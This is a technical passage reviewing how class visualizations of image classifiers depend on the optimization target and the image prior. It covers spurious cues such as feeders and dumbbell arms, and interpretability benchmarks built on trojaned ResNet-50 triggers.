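In that version, the class term's multiplier is 100,000 times the prior term's. The noise, at 10^−17, has practically no effect because 32-bit arithmetic rounds it away when it is added to a number of ordinary size. For a class term with multiplier 1, the Langevin formula would give noise of about 1.4, some 14 percent of the average activation in the code. The procedure is therefore much closer to optimization than to sampling, and the pictures aren't really draws from p(x | c). Nguyen and colleagues chose the multipliers by eye. Larger noise often made the images worse and did not reliably make them more varied.

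The prior term mattered even though its weight, ε1, was tiny. With ε1 set to zero, a run for "planetarium" stayed at a single image. With a small ε1 it moved from one planetarium to another, and with a large ε1 it moved to generic images unrelated to the class. Perhaps a small weight is enough because the gradient of log p_c nearly vanishes once p_c is close to 1, which leaves the prior term to determine the direction of the updates.

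Nguyen and colleagues compared their images with real photographs and with those of AC-GAN, which then held the record for ImageNet resolution. Inception accuracy is the share of pictures that Inception, a standard classifier, assigns to the intended class. The Inception score is higher when Inception classifies single pictures confidently and finds many classes in the whole set. Similarity is measured between pairs of pictures from the same class, so a lower value means more variety. The last column gives the number of classes with more variety than the least varied class in ImageNet.

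| Images | Size in pixels | Inception accuracy | Inception score | Similarity within a class | Sufficiently varied classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 256 | 76.1% | 210.4 | 0.10 | 999 of 1,000 |
| Plug & Play | 256 | 59.6% | 60.6 | 0.23 | 829 of 1,000 |
| Plug & Play, shrunk | 128 | 54.8% | 47.7 | 0.25 | 770 of 1,000 |
| AC-GAN | 128 | 10.1% | not given | not given | 847 of 1,000 |

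Inception recognized the Plug & Play images far more often than AC-GAN's. Nguyen and colleagues call the diversity of the two similar, citing 829 against 847 classes, but at equal image size the count is 770 against 847. These results are now of historical interest, since BigGAN, a generator published about two years later, reached an Inception score of 233.1 at the larger image size.

### DeepInversion: a prior stored in the classifier

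In *Dreaming to Distill*, Yin, Molchanov and colleagues (2019) wanted to train a new network to imitate an old one without the old one's training photographs. Their method, DeepInversion, optimizes noise into substitute photographs. Its class term is a classification loss (they give cross-entropy as an example), so the target is in effect log p_c. Görgün and colleagues later described DeepInversion as optimizing the logit, which doesn't match that loss.

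DeepInversion takes its prior from the network under study. Many classifiers contain batch-normalization layers, which rescale activations during training and keep a running mean and variance for every channel. These statistics summarize how the training photographs activated each layer. DeepInversion penalizes the distance between them and the same statistics for a batch of synthetic images. It also penalizes the sum of squared pixels and the differences between neighbouring pixels. An optional term favours images on which the old and new networks disagree, to make the images more varied.

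Yin and colleagues trained new networks only on such images and tested them on real photographs from CIFAR-10, which has ten classes. The old network was either a ResNet-34 with 95.42 percent accuracy or a VGG-11 with 92.34 percent.

| What shaped the synthetic images | New ResNet-18, taught by ResNet-34 | New VGG-11, taught by VGG-11 |
|---|---|---|
| Class term only | 13.61% | 13.55% |
| plus pixel penalties | 29.98% | 36.59% |
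| plus batch-normalization statistics | 91.43% | 84.16% |
| plus disagreement term | 93.26% | 90.78% |

Guessing would give 10 percent. Every row used the same class term, and the old network correctly labeled all the example images that Yin and colleagues show for the different versions, so the improvement came from the priors. The experiment doesn't compare log p_c with the logit, but it shows that cross-entropy can work well in a run that starts from noise without a separate generator.

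Görgün and colleagues compared DeepInversion with MACO and an older method, both of which maximize the logit and optimize the image as a set of frequencies. Their own method, VITAL, matches the activations of 50 real images of the class and has no class term. The table gives their results for ResNet-50. The distance to real images is computed from ResNet-50's internal features, and lower is better. The last column gives the share of pictures that CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions, assigned to the right class. CLIP's share for real photographs was 69.1 percent.

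| Method | Class term | Classified as intended by ResNet-50 | Distance to real images | Recognized by CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older frequency method | logit | 21.3% | 422 | 6.7% |
| MACO | logit | 29.4% | 361 | 12.9% |
| DeepInversion | cross-entropy | 100% | 36 | 29.9% |
| VITAL | none | 99.9% | 59 | 66.6% |

Maximizing the logit often failed to produce an image that the network assigned to the class. This agrees with the hartebeest argument, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the target. The two logit methods optimize random crops, typically about a quarter of the image, so the network never processes the whole image during optimization. DeepInversion also has a much stronger prior, and it depends heavily on optimizing many images together. With batches of one image instead of 64, the distance to real images rose from 36 to 124, and CLIP recognized only 4.7 percent.

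Görgün and colleagues also report that the network assigned real tiger images a probability of 0.8625 for "tiger" and 0.1363 for "tiger cat". The probabilities were 0.8609 and 0.1382 for VITAL, and 0.9984 and 0.0013 for the DeepInversion tiger. Optimizing log p_c can thus produce a tiger that is less ambiguous than a typical photograph of one. By Bayes' rule, true samples from p(x | c) would include the ambiguous tigers as well.

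### Classifiers trained to resist small changes

Adversarial training is another way to build the prior into the classifier. It trains the network on slightly altered images, which pushes it toward features that people can see. *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier* (Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues, 2019) showed that gradient steps on the input of such a network can produce realistic images without a generator or smoothness penalty.

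For each class, they drew a blurry starting image from a Gaussian with the mean and pixel covariance of the training images. They then minimized "the loss L of label y" while keeping the image within a fixed distance of the start. They describe this as maximizing the class score in some places and the class probability in others. They state that L is cross-entropy for a related task, filling in missing parts of a photograph. The formula for generating whole images uses the same symbol, so its target was probably also log p_c.

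On ImageNet, the images generated by Santurkar and colleagues reached an Inception score of 259.0, above BigGAN's 233.1 and below the 331.9 of the training photographs. Their Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the features of generated and real images and is better when lower, was 36.0, against BigGAN's 7.4. They explain the conflict by noting that their images are in essence adversarial examples, which often fool other networks too, and that the Inception score is higher when images are classified confidently. On CIFAR-10, their Inception score of 7.5 was below BigGAN's 9.22. The ImageNet classifier used to generate the images was only 45 percent accurate on photographs.

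No separate generator adds details to these images, though the starting image does carry colours and a rough layout from real photographs of the class. However, the method works only for networks trained to be robust. *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022) states that maximizing a class probability adds meaningful features if the classifier is robust, and imperceptible, meaningless changes if it is not. Images from a robust network may therefore reveal little about the cues that an ordinary network uses.

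### Joint and conditional gradients in diffusion models

The strongest image models used with classifiers are diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images. They generate an image by starting from pure noise and removing a little at each of many steps, often 250. In 2021, Dhariwal and Nichol introduced classifier guidance, which adds a multiple of ∇log p_c to every step. Like a Plug & Play update, each step then combines a denoising term, a classifier gradient, and fresh noise.

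In *Elucidating The Design Space of Classifier-Guided Diffusion Generation*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2023) compared the logit and the log-probability in this setting. They call the gradient of the logit the joint direction, because the exponential of a logit can serve as a joint density of image and class, and they call the gradient of log p_c the conditional direction. If each class j follows a Gaussian with unit variance and centre μ_j, the joint direction for class c is μ_c − x, which points toward the class centre. The conditional direction is Σ_j p_j (μ_c − μ_j), which points away from the other centres and can lead to regions with few images, as in the example with centres at 0 and 2.

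They then used a score that lies between the two:

z_c − log Σ_j exp(τ2 z_j)

At τ2 = 1 this is log p_c. At τ2 = 0 the second term is a constant, which leaves the plain logit. Lower values of τ2 weaken the subtraction of the other classes, and the score again changes when the same function is added to all the logits. The table gives the FID for several values of τ2. The last column, computed from the formula, shows how much upward push on the class's own logit remains when the classifier is certain.

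| τ2 | FID (lower is better) | Remaining push on the class's own logit |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 6.20 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 5.62 | 0.2 |
| 0.7 | 5.45 | 0.3 |
| 0.5 | 5.27 | 0.5 |
| 0.3 | 5.30 | 0.7 |

Moving halfway toward the logit cut the FID by 15 percent. Values of 0.5 and 0.3 did about equally well, and the sweep did not include the plain logit.

Ma and colleagues attribute the gain to the gradient's better direction, but their own pictures of the gradients suggest it may come as much from the gradient's length. With τ2 = 1, the outline of a dog in the gradient faded over the last 50 steps, while with τ2 = 0.5 it grew clearer. By then the classifier was probably certain, so log p_c had almost no gradient left. The 2013 comparison has the same ambiguity.

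Bayes' rule doesn't determine which target to use here either, because Ma and colleagues also gave the diffusion model the class label. The model already represented p(x | c), so by Bayes' rule it needed no class term. The guidance makes images more typical of the class than the model would by itself, and the FID shows which kind of guidance works best in practice.

Other changes helped by similar amounts. Giving the classifier the diffusion model's current guess at the finished image, instead of the noisy image, lowered the FID from 8.61 to 7.17. Replacing the classifier's sharp-cornered activation functions with smooth ones lowered it further, to 6.61. The final system used an ordinary ResNet-101 and reached an FID of 2.19 on 50,000 images. The diffusion model scored 5.91 without guidance, 2.97 with a classifier trained on noisy images, and 2.43 with classifier-free guidance, which compares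 the diffusion model's own predictions with and without the label.

Ma and colleagues also measured calibration, meaning how closely a classifier's confidence matches its accuracy. Of three classifier set-ups, the one with the smallest calibration error gave the lowest FID and the one with the largest gave the highest. This fits the Bayes argument, which assumes p_c is a true probability on the images the procedure visits.

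### Separating the classifier from the prior

Someone studying a classifier needs to know which model contributed each detail of a picture, though this doesn't matter to someone who only wants good pictures. The extreme case is the diffusion model that receives the class label. It would draw a goldfish even without the classifier, so the goldfish in the final picture is hardly evidence about ResNet-101.

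A strong prior can also hide a feature that the classifier responds to. Suppose a classifier gives a goldfish in a pond a logit of 12 and one in a glass bowl a logit of 16, and the log-sum-exp of the other classes' logits is 9 for both images. The goldfish probabilities are then 0.953 and 0.999. If the image model makes the pond picture 20 times as likely, the pond gains 3.0 on the logarithmic scale. The bowl adds only 0.05 to log p_c, so the pond scores higher overall. With the logit as the target, the bowl adds 4 and scores higher. The probability target, though correct under Bayes' rule, hides the classifier's preference for bowls because the goldfish probability is already close to 1 without one. A much larger multiplier on the class term would bring the bowl back, but the result would no longer follow from Bayes' rule.

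The prior also limits what can appear in the images. Nguyen and colleagues replaced the classifier in Plug & Play with a network that writes captions, and generated images to match a given sentence. The system failed to produce good pictures of people and giraffes, which were not among the generator's training categories. Someone who saw only these pictures might wrongly conclude that the captioning network had learned little about giraffes.

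Some evidence suggests that a learned generator can represent the classifier faithfully. In their survey, Nguyen and colleagues describe a CaffeNet trained on photographs with the colour channels swapped. The generator behind DGN-AM had learned from normal photographs, yet the images it made for this network showed the swapped colours. The generator could also produce blurry and cut-up pictures. In Plug & Play, a generator trained on ImageNet produced images of alleys and hotel rooms for a network that classifies scenes. These checks show that the generator does not force every picture to look like its training data. But swapped colours affect every training image, and it is not clear that a subtle cue in a single class would appear as clearly in the generated images. Nguyen and colleagues still warn that a powerful prior raises the risk of misleading images.

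In the main Plug & Play experiments, the same AlexNet supplied both the generator's input codes and the class probabilities. Features that AlexNet doesn't detect are probably missing from the codes, so the prior and the classifier may miss the same features. When a feature is absent from a generated image, the image alone doesn't show whether the prior or the classifier caused the omission.

VITAL uses no generator, but its reference photographs also act as a prior. By default, when visualizing a class, it matches all the activations of real images, including those that play no part in the decision. Görgün and colleagues tried weighting each activation by its estimated relevance to the class score. For "agaric", a type of mushroom, the unweighted picture showed the whole mushroom, while the weighted one kept only the cap and the colour of the spore print. They found whole objects easier for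 people to understand and accepted some loss of faithfulness to the network's reasoning. They suggest that diffusion models could make the pictures more lifelike, but expect that keeping the diffusion model's own artefacts out will take further research.

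## Contextual and spurious cues that class visualizations have shown

When a classifier correctly labels a photograph of a hummingbird at a feeder, the photograph alone doesn't show whether the bird or the feeder led to the label. Activation maximization can distinguish the two cues because it starts from a plain grey image and adds whatever raises the target, whether it belongs to the object or its surroundings. If feeders raise the hummingbird logit, the optimized image will contain a feeder, with or without a bird.

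Feeders can raise the hummingbird logit because training increases the last-layer weight of any feature in h that helps to tell a class's photographs from the others. A feature that responds to feeders helps if feeders appear mostly in hummingbird photographs. The feeder is then a contextual cue, which is something that usually accompanies an object and raises the class score. It is also a spurious cue, because it predicts the label in the training data but isn't part of what the label means.

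In *Feature Visualization*, Olah and colleagues favor optimizing images over searching a collection for photographs that excite a unit, partly because optimization separates what causes a response from what merely occurs alongside it. They add that a strong image prior weakens this advantage, because the prior itself can add things that usually appear with an object.

### Using a cue, needing it, and having it in the training photographs

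An arm in an image made for "dumbbell" can mean three different things, and each has its own test.

- The classifier uses the arm, so an arm raises the dumbbell score. The clearest test is a photograph that shows an arm and no dumbbell but still gets the label.
- The classifier needs the arm, so it fails on dumbbells without one. To test this, someone has to take the arm out of photographs that show both.
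- Arms are only common in the training photographs and don't affect the score. The arm would then come from a generator, or from reference photographs whose activations the method copies.

A class visualization may look the same whether the classifier needs a cue or only uses it. Suppose two hypothetical networks classify dumbbells, and the strongest rival logit is always 8. In the first, the dumbbell logit is 12 for a dumbbell alone, 9 for an arm alone and 19 for both, so the network recognizes a dumbbell without an arm but also labels a bare arm as a dumbbell. In the second, the logit is 7 for either one alone and 12 for both, so the network predicts a dumbbell only when both are present. Maximizing the dumbbell logit would produce an image of a dumbbell and an arm for both networks.

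### Dumbbells, branches and shuffled frames

In the Google blog post *Inceptionism*, Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015) started from random noise and changed the image toward a chosen class, with the constraint that neighbouring pixels should be correlated, as they are in photographs. Their four images for "dumbbell" all showed dumbbells with a muscular arm attached. They concluded that the network had not quite learned what a dumbbell is, and guessed that its training images had perhaps never shown one without an arm holding it.

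The arm in the dumbbell visualization almost certainly came from the network, because a constraint on neighbouring pixels can't produce an arm. This is fairly good evidence that the network used arms to recognize dumbbells. The post doesn't show whether the network needed them, because Mordvintsev and colleagues report no test on photographs of dumbbells alone and no count of such photographs in the training set. They also don't state whether they maximized the logit or the probability.

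In their survey, Nguyen and colleagues describe a similar case that they did check with real photographs. They used DGN-AM, their generator method, to search for images that would make an image-captioning network write "A bird is sitting on a branch". The resulting images showed branches and trees but no birds. The network correctly captioned a real photograph of a bird on a branch, but when they removed the bird with Photoshop, its caption still mentioned a bird.

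The edited photograph shows that a branch was enough for the network to report a bird. Testing whether the network needed the branch would require a photograph of a bird elsewhere, such as on a lawn or in the sky. The generator is an unlikely cause of the missing birds, because it was trained on ImageNet, which has dozens of bird classes. Nguyen and colleagues leave open whether the bias is in the part of the network that processes the image or the part that composes the sentence. They show the edit for a single photograph, so we don't know how often the error occurs.

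The survey also describes a case where an expected cue was missing. Nguyen and colleagues synthesized whole videos for a network that recognizes activities such as basketball, and the frames looked unrelated to one another, which suggested that the network ignored frame order. When they shuffled the frames of real videos, the network's top label stayed much the same. This check matters more here than for the branches, because an optimizer may fail to draw something for many reasons unrelated to what the network uses.

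### Pasting a baseball onto a whale

Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, looked for cues in the layers before the logits. They studied InceptionV1, which won the ImageNet classification contest in 2014. An activation atlas is a map of the patterns that occur inside a network, and they made it as follows:

1. They passed one million training photographs through the network and kept the activations at one random position in each.
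2. They arranged these activations on a plane, with similar ones close together, and laid a grid over it.
3. They averaged the activations in each cell of the grid and optimized an image to produce a similar pattern of activations.
4. They estimated how strongly each cell supports each class by multiplying its activations by the gradient of the class's logit.

The images therefore visualize typical internal activations, labelled with the classes whose logits those activations raise. To compare two classes, Carter and colleagues sorted the cells by the difference in their support for the two classes. Any function added to every logit cancels out in this difference.

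In the comparison of "grey whale" with "great white shark", one cell on the shark side looked like the red stitching of a baseball, and it supported "baseball" more than any other class. When Carter and colleagues pasted a small baseball into a photograph of a grey whale, the network's top label changed to "great white shark". With a larger baseball, it changed to "baseball". In the comparison of "snorkel" with "scuba diver", a round, shiny, metallic cell on the diver side mostly supported "steam locomotive". Carter and colleagues think the network uses its locomotive features to detect air tanks. Adding a patch that resembled the cell to a snorkel photograph had a similar effect. In the comparison of "frying pan" with "wok", the wok side had noodles. A patch of noodles lowered the "frying pan" score, but by less than the other patches had lowered the scores for "grey whale" and "snorkel".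 Carter and colleagues expected this because the difference in support was smaller.

They then tried ten patches for each pair of classes on 1,000 training photographs. The patches changed the label to the intended class in about two out of five photographs, and in about half when they chose the best corner and size for each photograph. A patch might work by covering part of the original object, so they also tested patches of random noise for comparison. They tested only one network, and say many pairs of classes don't yield such patches.

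Noodles are a contextual cue for woks, and Carter and colleagues suspect that the training set simply had more woks with noodles than frying pans with noodles. Photographs of sharks presumably contain hardly any baseballs, but the network responds to a baseball because the same detector covers red stitching and a shark's white teeth and pink mouth. Carter and colleagues call this a "multi-use" feature. If a visualization of "great white shark" contained something like a baseball, it would be a mistake to look for baseballs in the training photographs of sharks.

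### Searching ImageNet for spurious cues

Single examples don't show how common such cues are. Two groups have searched ImageNet for them systematically, using visualizations of parts of a logit. Each feature j contributes w_cj × h_j to the logit for class c, so one can visualize the largest contributions separately. Both groups used an adversarially trained ResNet-50, which can be visualized with little or no image prior, so less of what appears in the images can come from another model.

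For each class, Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient ImageNet*, took the photographs that the network assigned to that class and selected the five of the network's 2,048 last-layer features that contributed most to the class logit on average. For each feature, they showed crowd workers the five photographs that activated it most, heatmaps of the activating regions, and versions of the photographs optimized to activate it more strongly. Five workers judged whether the feature belonged to the main object, a separate object or the background. Singla and Feizi counted the feature as spurious if a majority chose a separate object or the background.

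The optimized images helped where a heatmap was ambiguous. In one photograph, the heatmap covered both a cougar and some wires. The optimized version exaggerated the wires, which showed that the feature responded to them.

Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, split the logit differently. Single features often respond to the same subset of a class's photographs, so a list of the top five can be repetitive. Neuhaus and colleagues applied principal component analysis to the products w_cj × h_j over all training photographs of a class. This method finds the combinations of features that vary most from photograph to photograph. The logit then becomes

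z_c(x) = constant + α_1(x) + α_2(x) + …

where α_l(x) is the contribution of component l for image x. For "hummingbird", the second component corresponded to feeders, which are visible in 15 percent of the training photographs. The third corresponded to parts of feeders, in another 15 percent. Singla and Feizi's method, applied to the same class, had missed them.

To visualize a component, Neuhaus and colleagues started from a grey image and maximized α_l for 200 steps while limiting the total change to the image. They did this for the 128 components with the most variance and kept the ten whose images got the highest probability for the class. A machine-learning researcher marked a component as spurious if its image mainly showed something other than the class object, the five strongest training photographs all showed the same thing, and the heatmaps lay mostly off the object. A second person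 checked every marked component.

| | Singla and Feizi | Neuhaus and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Classes examined | 232 | 1,000 |
| Parts of the logit judged per class | 5 | 10 |
| Judged spurious | 160 | 322 |
| Classes with at least one | 93 | 233 |
| How they confirmed the effect | noise added to the cue's region | photographs that show only the cue |

The share of affected classes is 40 percent in the first search and 23 percent in the second, but the two figures are not directly comparable. Singla and Feizi chose their 232 classes partly because networks do especially well or especially badly on them. They also counted any feature outside the object, while Neuhaus and colleagues looked only for cues that trigger the label on their own. Both figures could be too low. Singla and Feizi found more spurious features at the fourth and fifth ranks than at higher ranks, so a longer list would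 probably have turned up more.

Singla and Feizi took the 65 training photographs in each class that most activated a feature, and added noise to the regions that the feature's heatmap marked. The noise was weak enough that a person could still see what was there. For "drake", a male duck, an ordinary ResNet-50 was 95.4 percent accurate on the clean photographs. Noise on a spurious region such as the water lowered accuracy by at least 41.5 percentage points, while noise on a region of the bird itself, such as the head, lowered it by at most 4.6. In 34 of the 93 affected classes, noise on some spurious region lowered accuracy by at least 20 points more than noise on some region of the object.

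These results suggest that the ResNet-50 needs water to recognize many drakes. But the noise puts an unfamiliar texture where the water was, which may itself lower the accuracy. The test also used the photographs in which the cue was most prominent. Photographs of drakes on grass would provide a more direct test. Across all the classes, four ordinary networks lost about as much accuracy from noise on spurious regions as from noise on the objects.

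Neuhaus and colleagues tested the opposite case, in which the cue appears without the object. They ranked the nine million photographs in another collection, OpenImages, by the value of a spurious component, and searched the top ones for pictures that showed the cue but not the object. They found photographs of bird feeders that four networks all labelled "hummingbird", graffiti that they labelled "freight car", and eucalyptus plants that they labelled "koala". Three of the four were ordinary networks that had played no part in the search. The networks labelled two of the feeder pictures "hummingbird" even though a bee sits on the feeder and ImageNet has a class for bees.

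ImageNet accuracy doesn't reveal this kind of error, because the test photographs hardly ever show a feeder without a hummingbird. Such errors show up in the test set only when two classes share a cue. For example, jets of water appear in photographs of both fireboats and fountains, but more often with fireboats, and the networks label many fountains "fireboat".

For a wider test, Neuhaus and colleagues collected 75 photographs for each of 100 cues and measured how well a network's class probability separates them from photographs of the class itself. The score is the chance that a photograph of the class gets a higher probability than a photograph of the cue, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Their own adversarially trained network scored 0.63. Three newer networks trained only on the standard ImageNet scored between 0.80 and 0.88. Four that had first trained on a larger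 version, in which bird feeders, flags and eucalyptus are classes of their own, scored between 0.89 and 0.92. A photograph entered the collection only if at least two of four networks mislabeled it. The scores therefore show that the cues can trigger the label, but not how often an ordinary photograph of a feeder would.

Neuhaus and colleagues also corrected the logit by subtracting the contribution of each spurious component whenever it was positive. Their own network's score rose from 0.63 to 0.76, while its accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 57.4 to 56.8 percent. Some of the photographs it no longer classified correctly didn't show the object, such as pictures labelled "puck" in which the puck lay outside the cropped area. On average, then, this network's accuracy depended little on the cues, although the average could hide a few exceptions like the drakes. The ordinary networks also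 lost almost no accuracy, but their scores improved much less, by at most 0.025 in the main comparison, so they probably still responded to most of the cues.

### Cues that several classes share

A feeder favours one class, so adding one to the image raises both that class's logit and its probability, at least until the probability is close to 1. But many contextual cues favour several classes. In the middle layers of InceptionV1, Carter and colleagues found cells that show only water and support "starfish", "stingray", "sea lion" and "hippopotamus". Whether a class visualization includes a cue like this depends on the target.

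In this constructed example, a classifier has 1,000 classes and every logit starts at 0. Each portion of open water in the image adds 3 to the logits of both "grey whale" and "great white shark" and leaves the other 998 unchanged. The table shows the values of three possible targets for "grey whale" as the optimizer adds water.

| Portions of water | Whale logit | Whale log-probability | Whale logit minus shark logit | Whale probability |
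|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −6.91 | 0 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 3 | −3.95 | 0 | 0.019 |
| 2 | 6 | −1.50 | 0 | 0.224 |
| 3 | 9 | −0.75 | 0 | 0.471 |
| 4 | 12 | −0.70 | 0 | 0.498 |

Each portion of water adds 3 to the whale logit, and further portions would keep raising it as long as the network responded to them. The first portion raises the whale's log-probability by almost as much, because it raises the whale's logit relative to those of the 998 classes that have nothing to do with the sea. The fourth raises it by only 0.06, because by then the shark is the only other class with a substantial probability, and water raises its logit equally. The difference between the two logits, which is the log-odds of a whale against a shark, doesn't change.

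Suppose the optimizer can also draw mottled grey skin, which adds 2 to the whale logit and nothing to the others. A portion of water always raises the whale logit one and a half times as much as a portion of skin. The same is true of the log-probability at the start, but after three portions of water, skin raises it about six times as fast as more water does. Maximizing the logit would produce mostly sea, while maximizing the log-probability would produce some sea and then more and more whale. Maximizing the difference between the whale and shark logits would produce no water, and someone might conclude that the classifier ignores it. That would be correct for telling whales from sharks, but water still helps the network tell a whale from a teapot.

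The example assumes that water helps both animals equally. If each portion of water added 3.5 to the shark logit and only 3 to the whale logit, the whale logit minus the shark logit would fall, and the optimizer would remove water from the image. Even the whale's log-probability would fall once the shark was well ahead of everything else. Someone looking at these images could believe that water is evidence against a whale.

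Carter and colleagues faced the same choice when they made atlases for single classes. Their first filter kept only the cells that supported the chosen class more than any other. For "snorkel", this gave ocean, underwater scenes and colourful masks. But it would leave out fish, which often appear near snorkelers and raise the snorkel logit, if the fish cells supported another class more. They therefore added a second filter that keeps cells with strong support for the chosen class, even if they support another class more. For "fireboat", the cells with strong support at a middle layer showed windows, cranes and water, though the windows supported "streetcar" more strongly.

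The choice of target also affects the count by Neuhaus and colleagues, who used both kinds. They drew each image by maximizing part of a logit, so a shared cue could appear in it, but they then kept the ten components whose images had the highest class probability. In the constructed example, an image of pure water never gives the whale a probability above one half, however much water it contains. An image of a feeder can give its class a probability close to 1, because no other class shares that cue equally. Their list of 322 cues therefore probably favours those that belong mainly to one class, and may miss many that several classes share about equally. The list suits their purpose, which was to find cues that trigger a wrong label on their own, but it is a poor measure of how much classifiers use context in general.

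### Tumour types with the same glands

In pathology, the features that classes share are often part of the disease rather than its surroundings. Gustav and colleagues asked four pathologists to label real tissue images and class visualizations made from logits. They measured agreement among the pathologists with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for complete agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

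For the nine colorectal tissue types, kappa was 0.75 for the real images and 0.31 for the visualizations. The pathologists could recognize fat, lymphocytes, normal mucosa and tumour in many of the visualizations, but they often confused connective tissue with smooth muscle, which stains a similar pink and also has elongated cells. For the eleven cancers, agreement was lower even for the real images, and much lower still for the visualizations. The images for cancers of the colon, lung and prostate contained similar glands, because these cancers arise from gland-forming tissue.

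The classifier was 86 percent accurate on the eleven cancers, so it can separate types that the pathologists couldn't distinguish in its images. The pathologists' difficulty may be partly due to the logit target. Glands raise the logits of several cancers, as water does for the whale and the shark, and a logit target draws them whether or not they distinguish one cancer from another. The classifier may also rely on details that the images render badly or that pathologists don't look for. Gustav and colleagues didn't try a target that subtracts the other classes, which might have helped to tell these explanations apart.

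Their study measures whether experts recognize the images, which they describe as summaries of learned patterns, not causal explanations of the model's decisions. Recognition is a poor test for spurious cues, however. Neuhaus and colleagues cite a pneumonia detector that had learned to identify the hospital an X-ray came from, and the stain in tissue images could similarly reveal the hospital. Gustav and colleagues evened out the colours of the colorectal images but not those of the cancer images. A visualization could combine convincing glands with one hospital's shade of pink, and a pathologist asked only to name the cancer would have no reason to mention the colour.

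## Tests of whether class visualizations reveal a classifier's cues

Researchers can use real photographs to confirm a cue that appeared in a class visualization, such as the feeder in the hummingbird image, but not to count the cues the visualization missed. To count those, they need a network whose cues they already know, and the simplest way to get one is to plant the cues.

### Planted triggers

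Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, took a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and continued its training on data they had altered. The altered data taught the network twelve trojans. A trojan is a learned link between a trigger in the image and a wrong label. There were four of each type:

- A patch trigger is a small picture pasted into a photograph. A smiley emoji, for example, made the network answer "bullfrog".
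- A style trigger is a texture applied to the whole photograph, such as jaguar fur or wood grain.
- A natural-feature trigger is an object that was already in the photograph. Casper and colleagues relabelled photographs containing a fork as "cicada" without changing a pixel.

Natural-feature triggers most resemble real spurious cues, but they were unusually common. Casper and colleagues relabelled about 1 in 1,500 training photographs for each trigger, so the "cicada" class contained roughly 800 photographs of forks and 1,200 of actual cicadas. Even so, a fork changed the label to "cicada" in only 31 percent of the validation photographs that contained one. The other natural triggers worked in 37 to 43 percent, and the patch triggers in 92 to 98 percent.

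Casper and colleagues then used nine methods to make images for each target class, generating 100 per method and keeping the ten with the best loss. People looked at these images and picked the trigger from eight options, so guessing would succeed 12.5 percent of the time. A separate group of 100 people saw the images from each method, and another group saw the images from all nine together.

| Method | What it makes | What it optimizes | Result |
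|---|---|---|---|
| TABOR | a pattern added to photographs | a change of label to the target class, with size penalties | among the worst |
| Frequency-based, class unit | a whole image | the class logit | among the worst |
| Frequency-based, hidden units | whole images | ten units that raise the class logit | among the worst |
| Small drawing network, class unit | a whole image | the class logit | among the best |
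| Small drawing network, hidden units | whole images | ten units that raise the class logit | in between |
| Adversarial patch | a patch pasted into photographs | the likelihood of the target class | in between |
| Robust feature-level adversaries (two versions) | a patch from an image generator | a change of label to the target class | among the best |
| SNAFUE | real image patches that resemble generated ones inside the network | the target class's softmax probability, used to pick the final ten | among the best |

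With the best method, people picked the right trigger 49 percent of the time. No method revealed the style triggers. Showing the images from all nine methods together gave the highest average, but not by a statistically significant margin.

Two of the methods maximized the same class logit, but one was among the best and the other was among the worst. They differed in how they represented the image. The frequency-based method adjusts the strengths of wave patterns, while the other adjusts the weights of a small network that generates the image. The image prior therefore made a large difference even though the target was the same.

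The benchmark can't rank the logit against the probability, because the methods that aimed for a change of label also pasted their patches into photographs of other things, which changes the task. An image made from scratch for the cicada logit can gain a lot from wings and legs, and a fork is only one more way to raise the score. A small patch has less room for a whole insect, which may favour the fork.

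The multiple-choice format makes the task easier than real debugging, which doesn't come with a list of eight options. Casper and colleagues also point out that trojans tend to be strong associations, so they may be much easier to find than the bugs in an ordinary network. However, they tested only twelve trojans, and they don't treat failure on the benchmark as strong evidence that a method is useless.

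### The 2024 competition

The same trojaned network also contained four secret natural-feature triggers: a spoon (which produced the label "lawn mower"), a carrot ("drum"), a chair ("coho salmon") and a potted plant ("punching bag"). *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports on a contest with two challenges. One was to beat the 49 percent record on the twelve known trojans, which the entry RFLA-Gen2 did. The other was to guess the secret triggers by any means.

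| Entry | Approach | Target | Secret triggers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNAFUE | real image patches | softmax probability, for the final selection | 1 of 4 |
| Prototype Generation | whole images with a very weak prior | a cosine similarity instead of the logit | 3 of 4 |
| FEUD | an estimated trigger, redrawn by a diffusion model | the likelihood of the class | 3 of 4 |
| TextCAVs | a ranked list of words, no images | none | 4 of 4 |
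| RFLA-Gen2 | patches from a fine-tuned image generator | a classification loss for the class | 4 of 4 |

The strength of a trigger didn't determine whether the entrants found it. The chair changed the label in only 17.6 percent of cases, the lowest rate of any trigger, but four of the five entries found it. The potted plant changed the label in 40 percent of cases, and two entries missed it, although one of these guessed "Christmas tree", which is close.

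Both entries that found all four triggers compared the trojaned network with a clean one. TextCAVs measures how sensitive a class is to a concept such as "carrot", and it ranked concepts by how much more sensitive the trojaned network was than an ordinary ImageNet network. RFLA-Gen2 looked for classes that the trojaned network confused with the target class more than a clean network did. The comparison removes the cues the two networks share and leaves the planted ones. An ordinary classifier has no clean version to compare it with, and a second network trained on the same photographs would probably have learned the feeder cue too.

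Prototype Generation is the competition entry closest to ordinary class visualization. Its developers, Tagade and Rumbelow, had maximized the logit in earlier work, but the resulting images showed the class's strong natural features and hid subtler ones such as trojans. So for the competition they switched to a cosine similarity, presumably between the image's features and the class's weights, which doesn't rise when all the features grow in proportion. The images still tended to favor strong natural features. FEUD and RFLA-Gen2 addressed this problem more directly by penalizing images that looked like the target class.

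Maximizing a class logit favors whatever raises the logit most, so a secondary cue may never appear in the visualization. This limitation is unrelated to competing classes. The penalty used by FEUD and RFLA-Gen2 could help when the goal is to find context instead of the object, but it would also suppress a spurious cue that the penalty counts as part of the class.

### Explanation methods and cues that nobody suspects

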